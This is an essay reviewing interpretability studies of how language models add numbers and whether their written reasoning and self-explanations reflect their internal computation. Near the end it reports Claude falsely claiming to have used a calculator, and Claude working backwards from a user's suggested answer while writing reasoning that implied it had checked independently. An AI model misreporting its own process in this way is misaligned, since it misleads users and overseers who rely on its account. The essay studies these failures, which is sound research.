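A model that writes a sum from left to right has to account for any carry into the first digit before it has written the digits to the right. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied this in Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, using 10,000 problems that each asked for the sum of three ten-digit numbers.

They define a quantity called the carry potential, which is the combined contribution of all the columns to the right. Take 123 + 392 + 136. The tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11, so before the hundreds digit the potential is

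14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51.

Rounding down gives a carry of 1. The hundreds digits add up to 5, so the first digit of the answer is 6, and the full sum is 651.

Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates this potential on a continuous scale, with some noise, and then rounds it down. Errors should therefore be common when the potential is close to a whole number, where a small amount of noise can push the estimate over the threshold. If δ is the fractional part of the potential and σ is the size of the noise, the predicted error rate is

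P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ),

where Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. The best fit to Qwen's errors gave σ ≈ 0.05. With that value, the predicted error rate is about 16% at a potential of 1.05 and practically zero at 1.51. The observed rate of off-by-one errors rose and fell in the same pattern, and the curve accounted for about 80% of the variation (R² = 0.80). By this measure, 36+59 is a safe sum, since its units digits give a potential of 1.5, exactly halfway between two thresholds.

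The researchers pushed the final layer's activity along the direction that separates a carry of 1 from a carry of 2. Answers near a threshold flipped after a smaller push than answers far from one, which supports the idea of a continuous scale.

Probes could also read the column's own sum and the carry from the same vector. When the researchers used both readings to correct the model's answers, they got 86.7% of the digits right. Replacing the carry reading with the true carry raised this to 96%, while replacing the column reading with the true sum raised it only to 90.5%. The carry estimate seems to be the main source of error.

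This is only indirect evidence of parallel pathways. It shows that the final vector holds both a column sum and a carry estimate, and that the output responds to the carry, but not that separate pathways produced them. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not located the full circuit. Still, the results suggest that Qwen, like Claude, gets its carries from an estimate of size and doesn't need to pass a 1 from one column to the next.

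### The order of the steps across layers

Much of the work happens in parallel, but Anthropic's researchers explain why some of it has to happen in sequence. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is above a threshold. Suppose one feature detected every sum of 5, including 1+4 and 2+3. Together, these two problems have the same inputs as 1+3 and 2+4. So if the totals for 1+4 and 2+3 are both above the threshold, the total for 1+3 or 2+4 must be above it too, and the feature would also respond to a sum of 4 or 6. A general sum feature therefore needs an intermediate step, which the lookup features provide.

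Llama's neurons are less restricted, because each one multiplies two separate readings of the residual stream. This is useful for adding angles, since

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

On the questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons used one reading mostly for the starting time and the other mostly for the number of hours to add. Feucht and colleagues suggest that this separation helps the model combine the two numbers. Both numbers have to reach the equals sign before any neuron there can add them.

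Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, tested when Llama 3 8B combines the numbers in a sum. For the first 15 layers, they replaced the activity at each token with its average over other problems containing the same token in the same place, so no token could hold information about the particular numbers elsewhere in the prompt. They then let the last token read from the others for two layers and blocked it from doing so after that. On sums of three numbers, this restricted model still solved 99.5% of the problems that the full model had solved. The model therefore doesn't need to add the first two numbers while it reads the prompt and add the third later. On sums of two numbers, the restricted model solved only 85.4%, so it lacks something that the full model uses for simpler problems.

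Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, followed the later stages by training probes on every layer of the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B. Together with the other studies of these closely related models, the results give an approximate timetable for the last token:

| Layers | What happens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 15–16 | Information about the numbers arrives from earlier tokens | Restricted attention (Mamidanna and colleagues) and swaps of activity (Baeumel and colleagues) |
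| 18 | Groups of neurons combine the numbers into a sum | Swaps, and switching neurons off (Feucht and colleagues) |
| By 19 | The sum and its carries become almost perfectly readable | Probes (Yan) |
| 22–25 | For questions about months, the answer's position in the yearly cycle becomes readable | Probes (Feucht and colleagues) |
| 23–31 | The correct answer first becomes the top candidate for the next token | Reading each layer as if it were the last (Yan) |

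The probes for carries from the units, tens and hundreds columns all reached near-perfect accuracy by layer 19. In the schoolbook method, these carries are worked out one after another, from right to left. Yan's result is consistent with the model computing them in parallel, but it doesn't rule out the model computing them in quick succession over the few layers before layer 19.

A probe shows when information becomes easy to read, which may be well after the model has computed and used it. Yan's probes for individual digits became reliable only after about layer 25 to 28, yet Baeumel and colleagues could change single digits by swapping activity in layers 15 to 24, and extending the swaps to layer 28 made no significant difference. Another of Yan's experiments may explain the gap. By layer 19, probes could distinguish the sums from 500 to 509, which differ only in the last digit. That digit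 was already there, but probably not yet in a form that one probe could read across all sums.

Problems with more than one operation can add further stages to the same forward pass. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27, it used the intermediate result 9 without writing it down. Features for 4+5 pushed towards the answer 9, and features that recognised the type of expression helped pass the 9 on to the multiplication.

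The interventions on Claude and the neuron groups in Llama are the best evidence here for the first premise, since they show different parts of a sum proceeding independently. But this parallel work is only one step in a sequence. The model gathers the numbers, works on several properties of the sum at once, and then combines them into an answer. Text could describe this fairly easily. "The sum is near 92 and ends in 5, so it is 95" covers both of Claude's main pathways in one sentence, although one has to come before the other.

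## The carry a model describes afterwards and the carry it writes beforehand

Anthropic's researchers found no step in which Claude 3.5 Haiku carried a 1 when it added 36 and 59. But when they asked how it had reached its one-word answer, 95, it wrote that it had added the ones (6+9=15), "carried the 1" and added the tens (3+5+1=9). Other models write the same steps before they answer, when a written carry can still affect the result.

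### Checking the explanation against the circuit

The explanation might have been right if Claude had switched to the schoolbook method for this conversation, since the wording differed from the bare prompt "calc: 36+59=". Lindsey and colleagues checked this by making an attribution graph for the longer prompt, starting from the answer 95. They found the same features for the inputs, the lookups and the sum. We can therefore compare the explanation with the circuit part by part:

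| What Claude wrote | What the researchers found | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|
| It added 6 and 9 | A lookup feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5 | Yes, for the last digit |
| It carried the 1 from 15 | The last-digit pathway supplies the 5, and no step passes on a 1 | No |
| It added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9 | Features for numbers near 36 and 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92 | No |
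| It did the ones first, then the tens | The two pathways run in parallel | No |

Attribution graphs miss things, so Claude may have had a carry that the researchers didn't find. Work on other models makes this less likely, though it can't rule it out for Claude. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tested whether a Llama model uses the schoolbook method of adding the units digits, working out whether there is a carry, and adding the carry to the tens digits. The test swapped activity between pairs of sums in which only one had a carry, such as 27 + 45 and 23 + 45. In the middle layers, these swaps changed the answers as predicted, but the activity could just as well have represented the tens digit of the answer, which in such pairs changes whenever the carry does (72 and 68 here). With random pairs, in which the tens digit can change without the carry, the swaps failed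 completely.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports a neuron that tracks the tens digit of the answer, in layer 28 of 32 of the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. This gives little support to Claude's account of how it got the tens digit, because a model can represent that an answer has nine tens without having added 3, 5 and 1.

### Lossy or false

Barez and colleagues classify the explanation as "lossy, not false". Their reason is that it omits the lookup features.

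This view has some merit. Claude did combine the 6 with the 9, and that step determined the last digit of its answer. Its estimate of the whole sum also includes the extra ten that a person would carry, so "carried the 1" could loosely mean that the ten was not lost. As long as Claude adds correctly, a reader who believes the explanation will also predict its answers correctly.

However, the explanation is wrong about which parts of the calculation depend on which. In the schoolbook method, the tens digit depends on the ones column, but Claude's estimate of the sum stayed mostly intact when Anthropic's researchers disrupted the last-digit pathway.

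A sharper test would replace the lookup feature for 6 and 9 with one for numbers ending in 1 and 2. If Claude used the method it described, the ones would add to 3 with nothing to carry, the tens would add to 8, and the answer would be 83. If Claude used the method in the graph, it would look for a number near 92 that ends in 3, and answer 93. Anthropic's published interventions on this sum can't distinguish the methods in this way, because they amounted to 9+9 and 6+6, which also produce a carry.

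The closest test on another model gave evidence against the schoolbook method. When Baeumel and colleagues copied the units activity from a sum with a carry into another sum in Llama 3 8B, the last digit of the answer usually changed, but the carry did not transfer. They ran a similar test on the tens column, copying its activity from 347 + 482 into 347 + 231. An answer of 628 would mean that the carry had transferred with the digit, and 528 would mean that only the digit had. They concluded that separate mechanisms probably handle carries.

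Barez and colleagues' own definition of faithfulness also counts against their classification, because it covers how the causes combined, and Claude's explanation gets this wrong. They allow that text about a shortcut can still meet some of their criteria if it measurably affects the conclusion. Claude's explanation could not have done so, because Claude had already answered.

Claude's explanation is best described as a rationalisation with one accurate part, the lookup of 6 and 9. More detail could complete a lossy report, but it would not correct the false claim that Claude carried a 1 and added it to 3 and 5.

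### Why the explanation and the skill can differ

According to Lindsey and colleagues, the mismatch arises because Claude learned to explain addition by imitating text but learned to add through a different process. Developers do not program a model's strategies directly (Anthropic, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, 2025), so Claude's method did not have to match the carrying that people usually describe.

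One example can't establish this, but if skill and explanation come from different processes, a model should be able to have the skill for some time without being able to describe it. Researchers have since tested this prediction on other tasks.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) reports such a delay. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictitious characters, including Gregor Samsa, who had to choose between washing machines. Each character had hidden weights for five attributes, such as noise and price, and preferred the option with the higher weighted total. The researchers chose the weights at random, so the model could not infer them from common sense. The training data showed only which option each character preferred. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model to state the weights.

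The model learned to make good choices long before it could describe how it made them. After 1,000 training steps, the weights implied by its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the true weights, but the weights it reported had a correlation of only 0.25 with the implied weights. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. Smaller Qwen models learned to choose about as well but never learned to describe how they chose, and the weights reported by the 4B and 8B versions ended up negatively correlated with the weights implied by their choices.

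The researchers also looked for a cause inside the model. When they removed the trained changes layer by layer, the later version was affected five or six layers earlier than the version that gave poor reports. They suggest that a model can report what it has learned only if the information is present early enough for the layers that put things into words to use it. Consistent with this, a 14B model gave much better reports when they trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers out of 40. Nobody has shown that the same applies to addition, but it may be why Claude's explanation left out the method it used.

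### Training models to explain their own computation

If models explain badly because they imitate people, accurate explanations of their own computation might be better training data. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett (2025) found that models could report decision weights they had learned from examples. Further training made the reports more accurate, and the improvement carried over to some decisions outside the training.

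Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used the results of interpretability experiments as the correct explanations. In one experiment, they patched activity from "Rome is the capital of" into "Paris is the capital of" and recorded whether the prediction changed, and to what. They then trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to predict these results. It got 64% of new cases exactly right, compared with 5% without this training. In another experiment, the model had to predict how its answer to a multiple-choice question would change if a hint were removed. Training raised the score from 9% to 83%.

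Llama-3.1-8B, trained to predict the same results for Qwen, reached only 54% and 58%. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that a model has some privileged access to its own computation. They acknowledge that this was not quite self-explanation, because the trained copy was explaining the original model. They recommend checking such explanations against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

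Training a model to explain its behaviour also changes the model, so its explanations could go out of date. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its behaviour before the training, while keeping its behaviour close to the original. The behaviour still drifted somewhat. In cases with hints where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched its new behaviour 79% of the time, although it had never seen a correct explanation of that new behaviour.

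To see why, the researchers patched activity at many points in the network. Patches that changed the answer tended to change the explanation in the same direction (a correlation of 0.89), which suggests that the answer and the explanation shared some computation. Without the constraint on behaviour, the correlation was 0.53 and the explanations matched the old behaviour better.

An accurate explanation may still have no connection to the computation it describes. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-1B to report the activity of one of its own neurons at a given token. The reports were accurate on ordinary text. But when the researchers replaced the neuron's activity with another value, reports on late-layer neurons tracked the new value no better than chance at every token except the last. The model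 had learned to infer the neuron's usual activity from other signals instead of reading the neuron, which Tang and colleagues call causal bypass.

Training the model to report the neuron's activity after it had been changed at random largely fixed the problem. This also made the reports more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text. The ability did not extend to neurons or layers left out of the training.

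None of these studies trained a model to explain how it adds. Such training would risk causal bypass, because the model could learn to write "the sum is near 92 and ends in 5" from 36 and 59 alone, without any access to the pathways that produced its answer. To check for this, a researcher could swap the lookup feature and see whether the explanation changed along with the answer.

An explanation of this kind comes after the answer, so even a perfect one would not show what written reasoning does. To learn whether a written carry affects the answer, we need a model that writes the carry before it answers.

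### A written carry as an input

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied written carries in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. The developers of this open 32-layer model released checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model from different stages of training. Dalton compared three of them:

- The **supervised checkpoint** had learned to imitate example responses.
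- The **preference checkpoint** had also learned from pairs of better and worse responses.
- The **final checkpoint** had also had reinforcement learning on problems with answers that a program can check.

For some experiments, Dalton supplied the reasoning in a fixed format, with one line per column. In that format, 2,768 + 1,574 looks like this:

- Units: 8 + 4 + carry 0 = 12; write 2 and carry 1.
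- Tens: 6 + 7 + carry 1 = 14; write 4 and carry 1.
- Hundreds: 7 + 5 + carry 1 = 13; write 3 and carry 1.
- Thousands: 2 + 1 + carry 1 = 4; write 4 and carry 0.

The answer is 4,342. Once the units line is in the text, its "carry 1" is part of the input to every later forward pass. In the pass that produces 14, attention heads can fetch the 6, the 7 and the 1. The model doesn't have to work out from 8 and 4 whether there was a carry. If the units line ended with "carry 0" instead, a model that relied on it would get 13 in the tens column and a final answer of 4,332.

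A model that answers directly writes the thousands digit first, so it has to estimate the carry into it. Wen and colleagues found that errors cluster near the thresholds where the carry changes. In 3,648 + 1,357, the carry potential into the thousands digit is 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.015 = 1.005, and a slight underestimate would turn 5,005 into 4,005. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) could often reproduce models' mistakes in long sums by assuming that each carry near a threshold goes wrong independently, with a fixed probability. Writing out the sum from right to left replaces these estimates with exact digits.

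Dalton's results only partly fit this picture. All three checkpoints did best on sums with a carry through every column, getting 97% to 100% correct. They did worst, at 66% to 74%, on sums whose digits make carries look likely but don't produce a long chain of them.

### How much the writing helped

Dalton gave each checkpoint 128 sums of each length (two, four and six digits), asking once for the answer alone and once for a step-by-step solution. This table covers the sums for which the checkpoint finished both responses:

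| Checkpoint | Sums | Answer alone | Step by step | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 383 | 79.1% | 84.1% | +5.0 (0.0 to 9.9) |
| Preference | 312 | 83.3% | 80.8% | −2.6 (−8.0 to 2.6) |
| Final | 291 | 86.9% | 93.1% | +6.2 (1.7 to 10.7) |

Only the final checkpoint's gain was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but this doesn't show that reinforcement learning made the written reasoning more useful to the model. On the 290 sums that the supervised and final checkpoints both finished in both ways, the supervised checkpoint gained 2.4 points and the final checkpoint gained 6.2. The difference of 3.8 points could easily be due to chance (the interval runs from −2.1 to 9.7).

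The results also leave out sums that a checkpoint never finished. The final checkpoint often kept writing until it reached the token limit, and only 63 of its 128 six-digit sums are included. It got 87% right without writing anything first, so the written steps were not necessary for most of these sums.

### Finding the carry inside the model

Dalton next trained probes to detect whether a carry enters a given column. At the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the probes were right 71% of the time for the supervised checkpoint and 74% for the final one. Always guessing the more common case would have been right 57% of the time. Two-thirds of the way through the reasoning, the probes' accuracy had fallen to 57% and 61%, hardly better than that baseline.

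These probes did much worse than the near-perfect ones Yan trained on three-digit sums in Llama. Dalton had at most 192 sums to train on, some with six-digit numbers, so better probes might find more. So far, the results suggest that some information about carries is present from the start, and that the later stages of training did little to change it.

Three interventions tested whether the model uses this information. In the simplest, Dalton shifted the activity along the direction the probe had learned, from "carry" to "no carry" or the reverse. This favoured the answer with the changed carry no more than shifts of the same size in random directions did.

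For the other two, Dalton used pairs of sums with opposite carries into one column, chosen so that changing the carry should change only one digit of the answer. The tens column of 2,768 + 1,574 has this property. Without the incoming carry, the column adds to 13 instead of 14, but it still passes a 1 to the hundreds. An intervention counted as a success only if the model produced the complete predicted answer, 4,332 in this example.

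One method, distributed alignment search, learns which part of the activity to swap. Dalton trained it on 1,024 pairs and tested it on 64 others. The swap produced the predicted answer in one test pair (1.6%) for the supervised checkpoint and eight (12.5%) for the final checkpoint. The swapped part covered about half of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions, so the method had not isolated a small carry signal either.

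The other method, activation patching, replaced the layer 27 activity at the eight tokens before the column's calculation. It did not produce the predicted answer in any of the 64 pairs.

Dalton warns that these failures don't prove the model has no internal carry. The carry might be spread over several tokens or layers, or stored in a non-linear form, or the interventions might have been in the wrong place. The model also might not treat the carry as either 0 or 1, and Wen and colleagues' evidence that Qwen estimates carries on a continuous scale supports this possibility. According to Dalton, no study of addition has yet found an internal representation that researchers can change so that the digits and the carry both update correctly and the rest of the answer stays the same.

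Another possible reason is that, in the alignment search, the text had already stated the original carry twice, at the end of the previous column's line and in a separate sentence just before the intervention. Even if the swap changed an internal carry, later passes could read the original one from the text. The intervention would therefore have little effect on a model that relies on its written carry.

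*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) tested whether models write down values they have already worked out. It used problems where a model has to find one unknown, *b*, before it can find another, *a*, and writes something like "b = 5, a = 6". The study found no evidence that the model had worked out *b* before it began to write, and concluded that the model computes *b* from the numbers in the problem as it writes. However, its swaps could not rule out an earlier value at the positions it tested. If Olmo's carries work the same way, the model calculates the carry when it writes "carry 1" rather than reporting a calculation it finished earlier.

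### Exchanging written reasoning

Dalton had more success with changes to the text. In one experiment, Dalton used 77 four- and six-digit sums for which all three checkpoints had written usable reasoning. Each checkpoint was given the reasoning of each of the others, presented as its own, and then gave a final answer. The three did about equally well when they read the same text, and all of them did better with text from the final checkpoint than with text from the other two. The final checkpoint's advantage therefore seems to come from the reasoning it writes rather than from how well it uses reasoning already in the text.

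A second experiment used 100 easier sums, mostly with two digits. The supervised and final checkpoints got 99% and 98% of these right with no reasoning. Their scores fell to 89% and 91% when they had to continue from the supervised checkpoint's reasoning, and to 96% and 95% when they had to continue from the final checkpoint's.

On ten sums, the supervised checkpoint's reasoning led to a wrong answer, although both checkpoints could answer correctly without it. When given this reasoning, the supervised checkpoint repeated the wrong answer on all ten sums, and the final checkpoint gave it on seven. This is clear evidence that the text affects the answer even when the model doesn't need it. It doesn't show that the model calculates with the written carries, because a complete solution may already contain the answer's digits, and the model may copy them.

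Dalton also cut the reasoning off at different points and asked for the answer immediately. The checkpoints often gave the right answer before any reasoning, but their accuracy dropped sharply after the first few steps and recovered only near the end. Halfway through, at most 19% of the runs had reached a point from which the answer stayed correct. Dalton thinks this may be because partial results in the text pull the model towards an intermediate number, rather than because the model has lost the information for the full answer.

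### Hiding the carry from later steps

The most direct test of the written carries was to stop the model from reading them. Dalton split the reasoning for 101 sums into 5,598 short statements. For each statement, Dalton left the text unchanged but blocked all later tokens from attending to it in every layer, then measured how much the model's predictions changed.

Hiding a statement that used a carry changed the predictions more in the preference and final checkpoints than in the supervised one. Hiding formatting or a repetition of the problem had little effect in any checkpoint. Most of the effect was local. In the final checkpoint, hiding a statement changed the predictions for the next statement about 65 times as much as for statements 11 or more places later. We would expect this if each column depends mainly on the carry from the column before.

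Dalton then let the models write their own continuations while the statement stayed hidden. All three continued from the same text, which the final checkpoint had written. Hiding only the statement that used the carry, such as "2 + 4 + 1 (carry)", had little more effect on that column's digit than hiding a random statement. The statement before it had often announced the carry already, so the model could still find it there. When Dalton hid both statements, accuracy fell much further:

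| Checkpoint | Nothing hidden | Random pair hidden | Both carry statements hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 92.9% | 89.3% | 57.1% |
| Preference | 78.6% | 71.4% | 60.7% |
| Final | 92.9% | 78.6% | 53.6% |

These figures are for the whole answer. For the digit in the affected column, only the final checkpoint showed a clear difference from the random pairs. Hiding the carry also changed digits in other columns and made the model less likely to finish properly, so Dalton does not attribute the whole effect to the missing carry. The preference checkpoint shows that a model can rely on the text without using it well. Its predictions were about as sensitive to carry statements as the final checkpoint's, but it was less accurate when it wrote its reasoning out.

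In subtraction, the three checkpoints differed less in how much they depended on statements about borrowing, so the results for carries may not extend even to closely related tasks.

### The same words in different roles

Claude's "carried the 1" and Olmo's "carry 1" describe the same operation, but Claude wrote its phrase too late to influence the answer, while Olmo's was available to the passes that produced its answer. A reader can't tell from the wording alone which case applies. Barez and colleagues list Claude's explanation among the failures of chain of thought, but it is poor evidence about written reasoning because it shows only that a model can misdescribe a calculation it has already finished.

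When a model uses a carry it has written, the written carry is a cause of the next digit, whether or not the model had already computed the carry internally. "6 + 7 + carry 1 = 14" can then accurately describe where the 14 came from without reporting any earlier computation. This is a problem for the argument that written reasoning is lossy, which assumes that the text describes computation that has already happened.

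The line gives the inputs and the result of one small sum, but it still omits how the forward pass got from one to the other. Dalton includes an example from 6 + 8 + 1 = 15, using a method that estimates which token a layer's activity favours. Just before the result, at layer 23, the estimate put 14, the total without the carry, ahead of 15 in every checkpoint. The method is approximate and this is only one example, but it suggests that even a single written step may have intermediate stages that don't appear in the text. A direct estimate of the whole sum could also influence the answer, since Olmo can usually add without writing.

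Comparing the two cases has limits, because the models are different and nobody has mapped Olmo's addition circuit as Anthropic mapped Claude's. A better test would use one model and one sum. A researcher could have Claude write "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1" before it answers, and then change the 1 to a 0. If Claude answered 85, it would have used the written carry. If it still answered 95, it would probably have relied on its internal estimate instead of the text.

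## Parallel routes to an answer while reasoning is being written

Addition may suit parallel computation unusually well, because a model can work out the size of a sum and its last digit separately. The argument for lossiness depends on its first premise also holding for other kinds of problem, and while a model is writing out its reasoning.

### Several heads writing one word

Dutta and colleagues looked for parallel pathways in Llama-2 7B as it solved their puzzles about invented creatures. Each prompt contained six solved puzzles followed by a new one. The model's solution to the tumpus puzzle has five sentences. The researchers split each one into two subtasks, choosing what it is about and completing it, for a total of ten. Three of the completions copy a fact from the question, and two infer a new one.

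To find which attention heads write the answer, the researchers translated what each head added to the residual stream at the last position into a token, as if it were the model's final output. They counted a head as writing the answer if this gave the right token. They then worked backwards from these heads to see which words each one read from, and which earlier heads had put the information there.

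Several heads wrote the answer at the same time, and they didn't all get it from the same place. Some got it from the question, some from the text the model had already written, and some from the solved examples. (Reading from the examples is a flaw in the model's method, because a creature that appears there has different relationships in the new puzzle.) How much the heads relied on the written text varied from sentence to sentence:

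| Sentence the model writes | How it gets the last word | Do any heads read that word from the written text? |
|---|---|---|
| Max is a lempus. | Copies it from the question | No |
| Lempuses are tumpuses. | Copies it from the question | No |
| Max is a tumpus. | Infers it | Yes, more than for any other sentence |
| Tumpuses are bright. | Copies it from the question | No |
| Max is bright. | Infers it | Yes |

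The researchers give counts of attention heads for a puzzle about Stella, who is an impus. When the model had to complete "Stella is" with "impus", seven heads wrote the answer and eight collected it from the question. When it later had to infer that Stella is a jompus, three heads wrote the answer, four collected it from the question, and another four collected it from "Impus is jompus", a sentence the model had just written. These counts come from simplified diagrams of a single puzzle.

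All the answer-writing heads were in the second half of the network, from about layer 16 of 32 onwards. Two other measurements changed at around the same depth. The words that heads favoured mostly reflected word pairs from the training data in earlier layers, and increasingly matched pairs in the prompt in later ones. Probes that detected whether two words in the puzzle were related, such as "lempus" and "tumpus", did best between layers 10 and 15 and then got worse. Dutta and colleagues conclude that the first half of the network moves information between related words and adapts to the prompt, and the second half writes the answer. The parallel work is therefore one stage of a sequence, as it is in addition problems.

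This supports the first premise, but less strongly than the addition results do. Claude's two addition pathways compute different things, whereas many of these heads deliver the same word. Dutta and colleagues infer that pathways with different sources also implement different algorithms, but a model could use the same copying procedure on the question and on its own text. What the written reasoning omits also matters less here. Someone who reads "Impus is jompus. Stella is jompus." will assume that the model used the first sentence to write the second. Half of the collecting heads did read from that sentence, and the other half took the same fact from the question.

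The researchers traced these pathways by following attention, without intervening on individual pathways, and they didn't study the MLPs. To make the tracing manageable, they first replaced between 475 and 663 of the model's 1,024 heads with average activity, depending on the subtask. The reduced model still gave about 90% of the full model's correct answers, but its remaining heads may have behaved differently than they do in the full model. The full model itself got every step of a puzzle right only 35.9% of the time.

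### Evidence from later models

In their January 2026 survey, Pan and colleagues cite this study as evidence that a model tries to solve the problem directly from the question while also following the written steps, and that the two approaches converge in later layers. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes it the same way. Both descriptions go further than the experiment did. Dutta and colleagues traced how the model got the next word of its reasoning, and the heads that read from the question were fetching that word. They did not test whether a separate pathway was already working out the final answer, "True" or "False".

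Later studies partly confirm the finding that many heads contribute at once. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) patched attention heads across the entire written reasoning instead of at a single token. The heads it identified affected several overlapping functions, including keeping the reasoning on course, producing numbers, and separating the worked examples from the new problem. The study concludes that groups of heads spread through the network support the reasoning.

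*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Qwen3, Llama-3.1 and Mistral models solve logic problems in distinct phases, with specialised heads that keep retrieving facts from the prompt. Llama-2 divides the work similarly. The study leaves open whether models also work this way when they write out their intermediate steps.

For models trained to reason in writing, much of the evidence concerns attention. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) found that, at the token where a model gives its final answer, on average 29% of its attention went to the written reasoning and 71% to the question. The study also shuffled the sentences of the reasoning to test whether attention depended on their content or only on their position. The difference was 7 to 15 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and at most 6 for the much smaller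 Qwen3-0.6B, so the larger model seems to respond more to the content. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) also analysed attention from the answer to the reasoning, in distilled DeepSeek R1 models, which are smaller models trained on a reasoning model's outputs.

These results fit the idea that a model uses both the question and its own text. But a model's attention to a sentence doesn't show that its answer depends on it. Pan and colleagues say the field still needs causal tests in realistic settings, since much of the evidence comes from toy models and synthetic problems. The findings about individual attention heads in Llama-2 may therefore not apply to the long, free-form reasoning of current models.

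### Testing individual routes in Claude

The attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku provide better causal evidence, because Lindsey and colleagues tested them with interventions. They found multiple pathways on almost every prompt they investigated, some cooperating and others competing. When Claude named Michael Jordan's sport, for example, one pathway started from features for Jordan and made "basketball" more likely, while another started from the word "sport" and made sports in general more likely.

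In the Dallas example, the route through Texas operates alongside a direct link from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, Claude completed the sentence with something other than a capital. Swapping Texas for California changed the answer to Sacramento. This shows that the longer route can outweigh the direct link, at least at the strength the researchers used, but not how much the direct link normally contributes.

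If Claude had written "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin", the sentence would have been a lossy report. Both of its steps would match steps the researchers found in the network, and only the direct link from Dallas to Austin would be missing.

The second case is a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also influenced words leading up to the rhyme, such as "like". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead.

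In another test, the researchers activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, and Claude ended the next line with that word in 70% of cases. In the carrot poem, the same kind of change had an effect only when made at the line break. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because Claude doesn't always plan or because their method missed the plan.

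This case shows that a model can represent two candidates at once and write only one, although the text is a poem rather than written reasoning. Later forward passes could use the plan through the internal vectors at the line break, where a reader sees only the break.

The third case includes an explanation that Claude wrote. The prompt described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea and slightly raised liver enzymes. It asked which one other symptom a doctor should ask about. Claude answered "visual disturbances", a warning sign of preeclampsia, which is a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

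Features for preeclampsia were active, although the prompt never used the word. Their strongest input came from the pregnancy features, followed by the blood pressure features. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders were active at the same time. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, Claude's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of those disorders.

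Claude then explained that the presentation strongly suggested preeclampsia and that visual disturbances were a critical red flag. This explanation is a good example of a lossy report because it correctly gives the main cause of the answer but omits the rival diagnosis. The omission would matter to a doctor who wanted to know what else Claude had considered. However, parallel computation did not force Claude to leave the rival diagnosis out, since the explanation came after the answer and one more sentence would have covered it.

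Another medical case is less clear. For a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, Claude suggested asking about chest pain, then gave a long list of reasons. Heart failure features received input from the breathlessness and swelling, as expected. Features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, also contributed to the answer but received only weak input from the listed symptoms. The researchers could not tell whether Claude had really compared how likely the two conditions were, so its written reasons could be either a lossy report or a rationalisation.

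Parallel pathways also don't always combine inside the network. In one prompt, Claude had to put together the first letters of four words, which spelled "BOMB". Separate pathways promoted the individual letters, but the researchers found no internal representation of the whole word before Claude wrote it. Claude had about a 10% chance of writing something like "BOMBO" or "BOMH" instead. The letters first came together in the output, so the written word could not have summarized a word that Claude had already formed.

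### Working backwards from a suggested answer

Lindsey and colleagues also compared written reasoning that matched Claude's internal computation with written reasoning that did not. In the first case, Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, and the attribution graph showed it computing the square root of 64, as it wrote. When the researchers changed the answer that the user suggested, Claude sometimes second-guessed itself but always ended with the correct answer.

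In the other problem, Claude had to find the cosine of 23,423 and then multiply it by 5. It can't calculate this cosine directly. When the user gave no answer, Claude wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation. When the user said they had worked out the problem by hand and got 4, Claude gave the cosine as 0.8. The graph showed that this number came from combining the suggested 4 with the 5 that Claude was about to multiply by (4 ÷ 5 = 0.8).

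To test this, the researchers suppressed the features for 4, for 5, or for dividing by 5, which moved Claude's response away from 0.8. They also changed the suggested answer, and Claude wrote reasoning that led to the new one. They could not explain why Claude used the suggestion in the first place, because their graphs don't show why an attention head reads from a particular word. They also chose the problem with a good idea of what they would find, so the example doesn't show how often Claude does this in ordinary use.

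The reasoning about the cosine is a rationalisation. Claude wrote that it found the cosine first and used it to get 4, but inside the network the 4 came first and determined the cosine. A reader would conclude that Claude had checked the user's answer independently, when it had only worked out what the cosine would have to be for the user to be right. Checking the cosine wouldn't reveal this, because 0.8 looks like ordinary rounding of the true value, which is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians.

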